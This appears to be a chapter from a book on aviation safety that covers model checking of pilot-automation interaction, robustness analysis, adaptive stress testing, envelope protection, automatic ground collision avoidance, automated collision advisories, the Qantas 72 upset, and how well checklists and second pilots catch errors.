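Simulator tests like Boeing's cover only the situations that testers think of and have time to try. Model checking, a technique from computer science, uses software to search every sequence of events possible in a simplified description of the machine and its operator. Designers can do this before they build anything.

### How model checking works

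The analyst describes the machine as a set of states and the steps between them. Suppose a machine has a guard that is open or closed and a motor that is on or off. It has four states, and the steps between them are opening or closing the guard and starting or stopping the motor. The unsafe state is the one with the guard open and the motor on.

The software starts with the guard closed and the motor off. It tries each possible step, records any new states, and repeats the process from those states until it finds no more. It soon finds that starting the motor and then opening the guard leads to the unsafe state, and it prints that path. If the designer adds a lock that holds the guard shut while the motor runs, the search still reaches the unsafe state by opening the guard and then starting the motor. If the designer also prevents the motor from starting while the guard is open, the search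 ends without reaching the unsafe state. This proves that no sequence of these steps leads there. But the proof applies only to the design as described, and a real lock might fail in ways the description leaves out, such as by jamming.

The analyst can describe the operator in the same way, either by the actions the operator is supposed to take or by what the operator believes the machine is doing. The software then searches the descriptions of the operator and the machine together.

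### An autopilot that did not level off

The computer scientist John Rushby used this method on an automation surprise from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One captain set 5,000 feet as the target altitude, which armed "altitude capture", a function that levels the aircraft off at the target. Just after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with nothing armed to stop it. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

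Rushby (2002) explains in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* that a very small description is enough to expose this problem. He used one variable for the autopilot's mode, another for whether altitude capture was armed, and a third for what a pilot might reasonably believe. That belief is that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The software searched for any sequence after which the pilot would be wrong about whether the aircraft would level off. It found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

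Rushby then tried a repair, worked out by hand by two other researchers, that kept capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. The search also found a problem with this version. If the pilot selected "altitude hold" during the climb, the autopilot would disarm capture without the pilot expecting it. Rushby changed that, and the search found a third problem, involving a second press of the capture button while the aircraft was levelling off. After one more change, no mismatch remained in any of the seven states the system could reach.

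He also added a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could flip at any moment. This caused many mismatches, but they no longer affected the pilot's actions once he added a light that showed whether capture was armed and assumed that the pilot looked at it before every action. That assumption is generous, since eye-tracking has shown that experienced pilots often miss changes on the mode display.

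Some displays do not give pilots enough information, even when pilots look at them. Rushby cites Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who described an autopilot then in use that left pilots unable to predict accurately what certain actions would do. A search can detect this flaw by looking for two states that look the same on the displays but in which the same action has different effects. Training pilots to pay more attention would not help, because the displays do not show the information they need.

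Rushby already knew about the surprise he was looking for, and he did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot. The new problems in the repair are better evidence for the method, because the researchers who proposed the repair had warned of possible side effects but had not reported these problems.

### Adding errors to a procedure

The pilot in Rushby's model could hold a wrong belief but had no procedure to follow or break. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) starts from the correct procedure and allows a limited number of departures from it. If the operator could do anything at any time, the search might show only that a pilot can always crash an aircraft.

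The analyst first writes the procedure as a task model, which breaks each goal down into activities and single actions and states when each activity may start, repeat and end. Software then changes the model so that, at every action, the operator in the model can do it correctly, omit it, repeat it, or perform any other available action before, after or instead of it. Combinations of these errors can also put the steps in the wrong order. A counter limits the operator in the model to a set number of errors.

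The method defines these errors by what an observer would see, following a classification by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel. It treats a skipped step the same whether the operator forgot it or chose to skip it, so it covers some intentional noncompliance without having to explain it.

Bolton and colleagues tested the method on a simplified radiation therapy machine, based loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats patients with an electron beam or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, and a metal spreader has to be in place to weaken the beam. The operator presses X or E to choose the treatment, Enter to confirm it, and B to fire when the machine shows that the beam is ready. The machine is unsafe if it fires at X-ray power without the spreader in place.

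Assuming an operator who made no errors, the software searched 1,648 states and found no danger. With one error allowed, it found a fatal sequence in 44 seconds. The operator wanted the electron beam but pressed X, which was the only error in the sequence. The operator noticed, went back, pressed E and confirmed. The spreader moved away, but the power was still changing when the machine showed that the beam was ready. The operator pressed B, and the machine fired at X-ray power.

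Bolton and colleagues then changed the machine so that it showed "ready" only when the power matched the selected treatment. With this change, the search found no unsafe sequence with up to four errors.

The method leaves out actions that come too early or too late, so it would miss the slow responses that matter for collision warnings. Other versions generate different errors. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, for example, Bolton and Bass had the operator misapply the knowledge of when to do each part of a task. Bolton later acknowledged that methods based on different classifications of error each predict some errors and miss others.

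### Which errors a design tolerates

A designer whose search finds one dangerous error still does not know how many others the machine can handle. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, define a machine's robustness as the largest set of deviations under which it still meets a given safety requirement. The set depends on the machine, the operator's expected behaviour and the requirement. A designer can compare two versions of a machine by listing the deviations that only one of them tolerates.

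A simplified takeoff procedure has four steps: release the gust lock, check that the controls move freely, set the flaps, and apply takeoff power. If the lock is still on during the check, the pilot notices and releases it. The unsafe state is takeoff power with the lock on or the flaps not set. The pilot may omit one step or swap two neighbouring steps, which gives seven possible deviations. The table shows what happens with and without an interlock that blocks takeoff power until the flaps are set.

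| Deviation | No interlock | Flap interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Omit releasing the lock | Safe, because the check reveals it | Safe |
| Omit the control check | Safe, because the lock is already off | Safe |
| Omit setting the flaps | **Unsafe** | Safe, because power stays blocked |
| Omit takeoff power | Safe, because the aircraft stays put | Safe |
| Check the controls before releasing the lock | Safe, because the check reveals the lock | Safe |
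| Set the flaps before checking the controls | Safe | Safe |
| Apply power before setting the flaps | **Unsafe** | Safe, because power stays blocked |

The original design tolerates five of the seven deviations, and adding the flap interlock makes it tolerate all seven. But the new design can fail if the pilot omits two steps. A pilot who neither releases the gust lock nor checks the controls can still set the flaps and apply power with the controls locked, as the Bedford crew did. Preventing this requires a second interlock, on the gust lock. An analyst who searched only for single errors would have concluded that the second interlock was useless.

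The search also doesn't check requirements that the analyst left out. If the flap interlock stayed active in flight, it might block the power that a crew needs for a go-around.

The takeoff design with the flap interlock tolerates a forgotten lock or a skipped check, but not both together. To account for such combinations, *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) describes robustness as a collection of sets, each containing deviations that the machine can tolerate in any combination. Here, one set would include the forgotten lock and another the skipped check, but no set would include both.

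Meira-Góes and colleagues used this definition to compare the Therac-25 with its predecessor, the Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks. Both designs were safe if the operator followed the procedure, but the Therac-20 tolerated more deviations. The Therac-25's designers had left out the interlocks because of their cost. The researchers found that, in their model, changing the software to ignore the keyboard until the turntable had moved into place made the Therac-25 as robust as the Therac-20.

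Their dangerous sequence switches from the electron beam to X-rays, the reverse of the one Bolton and colleagues found. Each group connects its sequence with the real overdoses. Both sequences may have been hazards, but the difference shows how much the result depends on how an analyst describes the machine's delays. The analysts also knew about the accidents beforehand, so they knew to include these delays.

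### When there are too many cases

The number of combinations grows quickly. Bolton and colleagues tried a task with only two correct actions, and the search ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes once they allowed eight errors and 16 possible actions. They recommend starting with one error and adding more until the search becomes too large.

*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small factory with one machine and a buffer that holds a single part. The description has six states and three actions, so there are 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 possible steps from one state to another. Seven of these are normal. Each of the other 101 may or may not be able to happen, which gives 2¹⁰¹ combinations, or more than a million trillion trillion.

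Most of these combinations are physically impossible. For example, the machine cannot finish a part it never received. Shih and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to list the deviations that could happen, and then used ordinary software to check every combination of them. GPT-5.2 listed 18 for the factory, which left about 262,000 combinations. Claude listed 26, which left about 67 million, and the check did not finish within 24 hours.

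The shorter list is easier to check but may leave out real dangers. For a communication protocol, Shih and colleagues judged 60 of Claude's deviations and 10 of GPT-5.2's to be feasible. Only five were on both lists, so GPT-5.2 missed at least 55 feasible deviations. Newer models may produce better lists, but the software's guarantees cover only the deviations on the list.

Mathematical proof can sometimes replace checking case by case. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) reports that directly checking the main table of ACAS X would involve at least half a trillion cases. It instead proves that, from certain starting positions, a pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, even if the other aircraft manoeuvres independently within set limits. Such a proof can show that an advisory is safe to follow,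 but it gives no guarantee for a pilot who ignores the advisory.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

Even a search that covers every case may return thousands of failures that will almost never happen. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) addresses this by looking for the smallest deviation that breaks a requirement, because small deviations are usually more likely. This works better for sensor errors than for human errors. Skipping a whole checklist item, for example, is a large deviation from the procedure that pilots make often.

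Adaptive stress testing uses probabilities directly. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, run the system in a simulator and let a search program choose the disturbances, such as sensor noise or another aircraft's manoeuvres. The program tries to cause a failure through the likeliest possible sequence of disturbances. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the disturbances at each moment and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states in which they occur, it looks for the failure with the highest value of:

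p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

Each term is the probability (or, for a continuous quantity such as wind speed, the probability density) of that disturbance in that state.

The program learns from each simulation and spends more time on sequences that seem likely to end in a collision. Like the designers of ACAS X, Lee and colleagues treat the problem as a Markov decision process, but their program looks for ways to cause a collision instead of ways to prevent one. It doesn't need access to the system's internal workings, so it can test complicated software that model checking cannot handle.

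Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X during its development to find the most likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft. They also searched for encounters in which the prototype failed but TCAS did not. This test is useful because a replacement can be safer on average but worse in particular situations. They reported their results to the ACAS X developers, who could use them to improve the logic and assess the remaining risk.

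The method cannot prove that a system is safe, because it may miss a failure. Its results also depend on the probabilities the analyst supplies. Suppose one near-collision requires a pilot to ignore an advisory (a probability of 1 in 10) and the other aircraft to turn at a bad moment (1 in 100). If the two events are independent, this near-collision has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Another requires three independent sensor errors, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so its probability is 1 in a million. A good search will report the first near-collision. But if the analyst assumes that pilots always comply, the first has a probability of zero, and the search will report only the one caused by sensor errors.

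### Errors that nobody listed

Engineers can describe a machine accurately because they design it, but in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) consider its operator much harder to describe. Rushby's method, for example, does not cover a pilot who is too busy to look at the display. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with simulations of pilots and automation to get the advantages of both.

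An exhaustive search still covers only what someone put into the description. If Boeing had used model checking on the 737 MAX but had included only the movement of the stabiliser, as in its simulator tests, the software could have searched every response to that movement without including the stick shaker or the conflicting airspeed readings.

In *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems*, Kang notes that even established lists of human errors may be incomplete, and suggests that systems should also monitor for deviations while in use. The system responds to a listed error as its designers planned, but takes a more drastic step, such as shutting down, if the deviation is not on the list. A radiation machine can safely shut down, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so the aircraft needs another response that is safe even when its designers did not foresee what the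 pilot would do.

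## Automatic limits and takeovers

An aircraft cannot shut down in flight when its pilot does something nobody foresaw, but its software can warn the pilot, resist the pilot's input, block it, or take control briefly and then return it.

| What the machine does | Example | If the pilot is wrong | If the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | Ground proximity warning | The pilot has to notice, believe the warning and react in time | The pilot can ignore it |
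| Resists | Boeing's soft limits | The pilot feels the resistance but can push on | The pilot can push through |
| Refuses | Airbus's hard limits | The aircraft stays within its limits | The pilot cannot override it with the normal controls |
| Takes control | Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16 | The aircraft recovers by itself | The aircraft makes a manoeuvre nobody wanted |

### Hard and soft limits

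Envelope protection is flight control software designed to keep an aircraft within a set range of speed, angle and load. On an Airbus, the limits are hard, so the software blocks any manoeuvre that would stall or overstress the aircraft, however far the pilot pulls the sidestick. Boeing's soft limits warn the pilot and typically make the controls harder to move, but the pilot can still exceed them.

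Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace this difference to the companies' design principles. Airbus requires automation to keep the aircraft within its normal envelope, while Boeing calls the pilot "the final authority for the operation of the airplane".

The best argument for hard limits is that pilots can react instantly without first judging how hard they can safely maneuver. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest climb the limits allow. The stall experiment by Landman and colleagues showed that surprise makes even trained responses less reliable. On US Airways flight 1549, stall protection was still available when the captain flew more slowly than he intended.

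Boeing's approach is better if the designers did not foresee the emergency or the computer has false data. Suppose a pilot can clear a ridge only by pulling hard enough to bend the wings. A hard limit would prevent the pilot from pulling that hard, and the aircraft would hit the ridge.

Whether a limit should be hard or leave the decision to the pilot may depend on the limit. A wing produces less lift beyond its stalling angle, so a pilot gains almost nothing by exceeding it, and a hard limit makes sense as long as the sensors are right. Load limits include a margin, so going slightly past one may damage the aircraft without destroying it. The case for letting the pilot decide is therefore stronger for load limits.

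Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach works if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots, and that neither is inherently better. Both companies' aircraft are very safe, but the accidents they discuss are a poor test of the two kinds of limit. In their Airbus example, Air France 447 stalled when its usual stall protection was off. In their Boeing example, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' inputs, so it did not behave like a soft limit.

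### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the student's instructor radioed three times for him to recover. At about the time of the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

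The US Air Force had already tried warnings. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, report that a quarter of the Air Force fighters destroyed over 40 years were controllable aircraft that pilots flew into the ground. Warnings had to sound early enough for a pilot to react, so they often sounded when there was no danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots who were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious missed them. Extra training did not prevent these accidents either, and the accident rate did not vary with pilots' flying experience.

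Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position on a digital terrain map and scans a fan-shaped area ahead, which extends into the turn if the aircraft is turning. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain. It then calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path touches the terrain, the system starts the recovery.

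The system therefore tests whether an escape is still possible, so a pilot can dive steeply without triggering it as long as a recovery would still clear the terrain. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that the system waits until after a human pilot would have acted, to reduce its effect on the mission.

An automatic recovery can start later than a warning because it doesn't have to leave time for a pilot to notice and react. One student's F-16 was losing roughly 900 feet per second. To give a pilot 3 seconds to respond at that rate, a warning would have to sound about 2,700 feet above the point where an automatic recovery has to start. Many pilots who dive on purpose would still be in full control at that height, so for them the warning would be false.

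Hobbs and colleagues use the general name "run time assurance" for a system that monitors a main controller and changes its commands only when safety requires it. The main controller can be a person, an autopilot or a neural network. They distinguish states that are allowed from states that are safe. An aircraft just above the ground in a vertical dive has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but no manoeuvre can save it. If S is the set of safe states and x(t) is the aircraft's state at time t, then:

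if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ t₀

An aircraft that starts in a safe state can stay in one. The set of safe states, S, must lie within the allowed states, and its size depends on what the aircraft can do. For example, a fighter can escape from some positions that an airliner cannot.

Newer versions of this idea change the pilot's command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching to a fixed recovery. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies one such method to an experimental F-16.

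### Why preventing collisions came last

Griffin and colleagues list three main requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions with the ground. If preventing a collision might cause harm or interfere with the mission, the system stays inactive.

FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version for other aircraft, explains why the system's purpose comes last. If the system cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, a recovery could fly it into the ground, so the system has to switch itself off. Pilots will also turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. Unnecessary recoveries can disorient a pilot and so contribute to an accident.

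The ranking does not seem to have reduced safety much. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Some of those pilots might have recovered without help. But the FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with the system had no accidents of this kind in more than eight years, which is hard to explain by luck given how common they had been. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

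Airliners are harder to protect in this way because they climb less steeply. The FAA VAIL Project's design for slower aircraft chooses among at least three escape maneuvers: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) warns that such systems can still activate too early, which disrupts pilots' work and weakens their trust.

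### Autopilots that fly collision advisories

On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly a TCAS resolution advisory itself. *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a position paper by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, describes the version on the A380. The autopilot follows the advisory and returns to the selected altitude once the conflict is over. A pilot who prefers to fly the advisory by hand gets guidance from the flight director. IFALPA wants any such system to offer both options.

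Airbus presents the function as a remedy for the poor compliance that EUROCONTROL found. The evidence that it helps comes mainly from simulations. *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011), from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, modelled the effect of giving this function to all types of aircraft with TCAS. Safety improved significantly as long as the autopilot responded within 4 seconds, whatever the researchers assumed about pilots' compliance and the share of aircraft with TCAS.

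The researchers also tried delaying TCAS's first advisories by 3 seconds, with an autopilot that responded after 2 seconds. This made the advisories more compatible with air traffic control. As with Auto GCAS, a faster response lets the system wait longer before acting and disturb normal flying less.

These models could not show whether pilots would leave the autopilot alone. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested this with airline pilots in a simulator, where a controller directed them through busy traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth. The researchers urged the pilots to use their own judgement (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*).

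On average, the pilots complied for 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68 percent of runs. A training programme helped, but changing the traffic display made no significant difference. Automatic execution increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced compliance with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which pilots let the autopilot fly the advisory in 83 percent of runs. When they disconnected it, the advisory was generally confusing and the controller had told them to do something else. An advisory to climb through another aircraft's altitude could easily seem wrong, because the autopilot starts by flying towards that aircraft. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories*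 (2016) reports that pilots disengaged the function in some situations where they had also failed to comply when flying by hand.

A higher average compliance rate can therefore hide a problem. Suppose 95 of 100 advisories are ordinary and 5 require the aircraft to cross the other's altitude. Automation raises compliance from 70 to 90 percent for the ordinary advisories and lowers it from 60 to 30 percent for the crossing ones. Pilots then disregard 13 advisories instead of about 30. But if disregarding a crossing advisory is ten times as dangerous as disregarding an ordinary one, the total risk falls by only 8 percent.

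Returning control to pilots also caused problems. After the conflict, pilots seemed to struggle to remember which autopilot modes they had been using, and the automatic manoeuvre had effectively erased speed or altitude targets from the controller. A pilot could avoid a collision and then fly through an assigned altitude because the autopilot was in the wrong mode.

A NASA experiment with helicopter pilots found no benefit from automatic execution. In *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023), 12 pilots flew a simulator with the helicopter version of ACAS X. Performance was similar whether the pilots or the automation flew the advisories, and no encounter ended in a near-collision. But the test was easy for the pilots, who knew that every encounter would produce an advisory and had no controller to talk to. They responded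 to all the advisories within 5 seconds.

The pilots sometimes stopped following an advisory partway through, most often because they thought a descent was bringing them too close to the ground. That is a good reason to let a pilot interrupt an automatic manoeuvre. In this simulator, the pilot could do so just by moving the control stick.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people aboard. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), one of the three units that supply air data started sending brief false values, or spikes. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pushed the nose down.

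The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the recorders measured a vertical acceleration of −0.80 g, enough to throw unbelted people against the ceiling. The captain pulled back immediately, but his sidestick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he could return it to its altitude. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, though less sharply, and his inputs had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

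The computers had acted on a false angle of attack. They normally averaged the readings from sensors 1 and 2 and checked them against sensor 3. If either of the first two readings differed too much from the middle of the three values, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with sensor 3, so they could act on a second spike if it came at exactly that moment.

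In Airbus's reconstruction of the first pitch-down, sensor 1 read 50.6 degrees while sensor 2 correctly read 2.3, so the computers used about 26 degrees. In response to this apparent stall, the stall protection moved the elevators 4 degrees, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6.

Airbus had considered sensor failures, but its reviews, simulations and tests had missed this combination. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. It rated the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic, and one case in that many hours was within the certification limit for hazardous failures of one in 10 million hours. Airbus later redesigned the software.

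The design also limited the damage, since the same spikes could not have pushed the aircraft into the runway during a landing. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the high reading lasted 2 seconds. The computers rejected any sensor whose readings disagreed with the others for more than 1 second, so they would have rejected the faulty one before the protection acted. The other function worked only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up.

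A soft limit would have let the captain oppose the false command, but he might not have prevented many of the injuries, because the first command lasted less than 2 seconds and he would have needed part of that time to react. Seat belts would have helped more. At least 60 seated passengers had theirs unfastened, and people not wearing one were injured more often and more severely.

### When a takeover is safer than a person

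Automatic takeover works best when the hazard is clear. Except when landing, a pilot has no reason to fly into the ground, so Auto GCAS rarely has to infer what the pilot intends. TCAS has a harder task because pilots often pass close to other aircraft on purpose and at a legal distance. It can also create one danger while resolving another, as the helicopter pilots feared when they received an advisory to descend.

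The system also needs reliable sensors and a safe response to doubtful data. The first version of Auto GCAS, in the 1980s, used a radar altimeter that measured only the height above the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. Terrain maps and satellite navigation solved that problem. When Auto GCAS detects that its data may be wrong, it can switch off and leave a conscious pilot flying. Switching off is riskier when the crew has come to rely on the protection, as it was on Air France Flight 447.

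When automation intervenes by mistake, a short intervention limits the harm. The false commands on Qantas 72 ended within seconds, and the crew landed safely, whereas MCAS could repeat its command for as long as the false reading lasted. But a short takeover helps only if the pilot knows the aircraft's state when control returns, and the Georgia Tech pilots sometimes did not.

False activations have to be rare enough that an automatic system prevents more crashes than it causes. Suppose pilots would otherwise hit the ground once in a million flight hours, and the system would prevent 90 percent of those crashes. If one false activation in 1,000 caused a crash, the system would cause as many crashes as it prevented at 900 false activations per million hours, or about one every 1,100 hours.

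Pilots would probably not tolerate hundreds of false activations for every real rescue, and some would switch the system off. If pilots switched it off on half of their flights, it would prevent only half as many crashes. Designers therefore have to keep the false activation rate well below the level at which the system would become dangerous.

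## The second pilot, checklists and incident reporting

Software limits guard against a few well-defined dangers, such as stalling or flying into the ground. Airlines rely on the second pilot to notice most other errors, and on checklists to prompt both pilots to look for them.

In the NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) examined how well these safeguards work on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every deviation he could see, however small. He recorded 899, about 15 per flight, and someone corrected only 18 percent of them.

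### What crews catch

Of the 899 deviations, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring, and 314 involved operating the aircraft, such as setting its systems or planning the descent. Each flight had between one and 38 deviations. But crews had many opportunities to deviate, since one airline's checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1 percent of their opportunities.

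| Type of deviation | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting a required verification | 113 | 1 |
| Using the checklist to set items instead of to recheck them | 48 | 1 |
| Omitting a callout or making it late | 211 | 12 |
| Setting a system wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Failing to call for a checklist | 13 | 10 |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong use of the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
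| All deviations, including other types | 899 | 161 |

Crews mostly corrected deviations that had visible effects. A wrong autopilot setting may turn the aircraft the wrong way, whereas skipping a verification usually changes nothing, because the item being checked was already correct. Crews therefore rarely noticed when they had skipped their own safeguards.

The other pilot made 63 percent of the corrections, thus correcting about 11 percent of all deviations. The pilot who had deviated made 17 percent of the corrections, and controllers and others made most of the rest.

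The 18 percent figure probably understates how well crews catch errors that matter. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier study of airline flights in which crews caught 36 percent of errors, and a simulator study in which they caught 63 percent, but Berman counted more trivial deviations. The most common, with 137 cases, was a late or missing "1,000 feet to go" callout before the aircraft levelled off. A pilot who is listening to a controller at that moment may reasonably say nothing about it, since an automatic chime sounds at the same point. But crews also failed to correct 30 of the 62 wrongly set systems, which is harder to excuse.

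Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. About 89 percent had no visible effect, and 44 led to an undesired aircraft state. On one flight, the first officer swapped two digits of an assigned heading while the captain was taxiing onto the runway. Neither pilot noticed, so Berman spoke up to prevent a possible conflict with other traffic.

With only one observer on each flight, nobody could check Berman's judgement. He also could not tell whether a pilot had missed the other's deviation or had seen it and kept quiet.

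### Why careful pilots miss things

Dismukes and Berman call their explanations "somewhat speculative", but the explanations fit what Berman saw. A pilot who has run the same checklist thousands of times can recite it with little thought, and reading each line feels slow. Pilots also find it hard to carefully check something they set a minute ago. They may remember setting a switch, but that memory can come from an earlier flight the same day.

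Looking at the switch does not always help. One captain responded "On" while looking at a switch that was off. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing". People tend to see what they expect, especially if they look only briefly.

Interruptions cause other omissions, and monitoring suffers when flying becomes demanding, as it did on Asiana 214. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) gives the example of a crew that missed the callout at 1,000 feet above the airport while struggling to descend quickly enough after a late clearance.

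Pilots also get almost no feedback on how carefully they check switches, because the switches are nearly always in the right position. The habit of checking can lapse without their noticing, as with the Bedford crew's control checks.

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight procedure and again on two checklists. As the aircraft climbed, they mistook the cabin altitude warning for a different warning that uses the same horn. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people aboard.

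Berman and Dismukes doubt that telling pilots to follow procedures will help much. They recommend slower, more deliberate checks, such as pointing at each switch while giving the response, and fewer checklist items that combine several checks. One airline's "hydraulics" item covered overhead switches and front-panel gauges, and some pilots looked only at the switches.

### Why two checks are weaker than they seem

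The Helios crew had three chances to find the same wrong setting. These checks were not independent, because the same two people made all three and expected the system to be on automatic. If the checks had been independent and each had missed the setting 10 percent of the time, all three would have missed it once in 1,000 cases.

Suppose that each pilot misses 10 percent of wrongly set switches. If the misses are independent, both pilots miss 1 percent. Now suppose that the crew is rushed on one flight in ten. Each pilot misses 55 percent of wrong settings on those flights and 5 percent on the others, which still averages 10 percent. If wrong settings are equally common on all flights, both pilots now miss 3.25 percent of them. In general, if two checkers have the same miss rate m on any given flight, and m varies between flights, then:

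P(both miss) = (average of m)² + variance of m

Multiplying the average miss rates gives only the first term.

As with the gust lock and the skipped control check, the crews that miss an error may also be more likely to make it. Suppose pilots set the switch wrongly on 5.5 flights in 1,000 when rushed and 0.5 in 1,000 otherwise, for an average of 1 in 1,000. An analyst who multiplies the averages expects both pilots to miss a wrong setting on 1 flight in 100,000. The true number is about 17, nearly all on rushed flights.

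The NASA data suggest that checks fail together. Crews that deviated more before takeoff tended to deviate more afterwards (r = 0.54). Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews.

Two checkers can also influence each other. A first officer who hears the captain say "set" has a reason to believe it, and each pilot may look less carefully because the other will look too. In a 2001 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that having a second pilot did not eliminate automation bias in professional crews.

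Engineers who estimate human error sometimes correct for this dependence. In a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann gave formulas for how likely a second check is to fail once the first has failed. If the second check would fail with probability p on its own, they used (1 + 6p)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + p)/2 for high dependence. If p is 10 percent, the formulas give about 23 and 55 percent. The analyst still has to judge which level applies.

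A second check catches more errors if it fails for different reasons from the first. For example, some electronic checklists sense the position of a switch, so they can catch a wrong setting even when both pilots are rushed. A sensor can fail too, but probably not because of time pressure on the crew.

### Challenging the captain

A pilot who notices an error also has to say so. In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain worked on a landing gear problem. Ten people died. The other two crew members either did not grasp how urgent the fuel shortage was or failed to make this clear to the captain.

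After this and similar accidents, airlines developed crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews to communicate, divide their work and make decisions together. It teaches junior pilots to raise concerns clearly, and captains to invite those concerns and listen to them.

The NASA observations, made between 2005 and 2008, suggest that rank still mattered. First officers who were monitoring corrected 12.1 percent of the flying captain's deviations, while monitoring captains corrected 27.9 percent of the flying first officer's. Captains may have noticed more, which could explain some of the difference, but simulator experiments that Dismukes and Berman cite suggest that first officers' reluctance to speak up also plays a part. In those experiments, captains tended to give commands while first officers tended to hint, and first officers were less likely to challenge an error if doing so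 would embarrass the captain.

Pilots sometimes fail to challenge errors for reasons other than deference. Captains and first officers both said most often that the error had seemed minor, and next most often that they had not noticed it.

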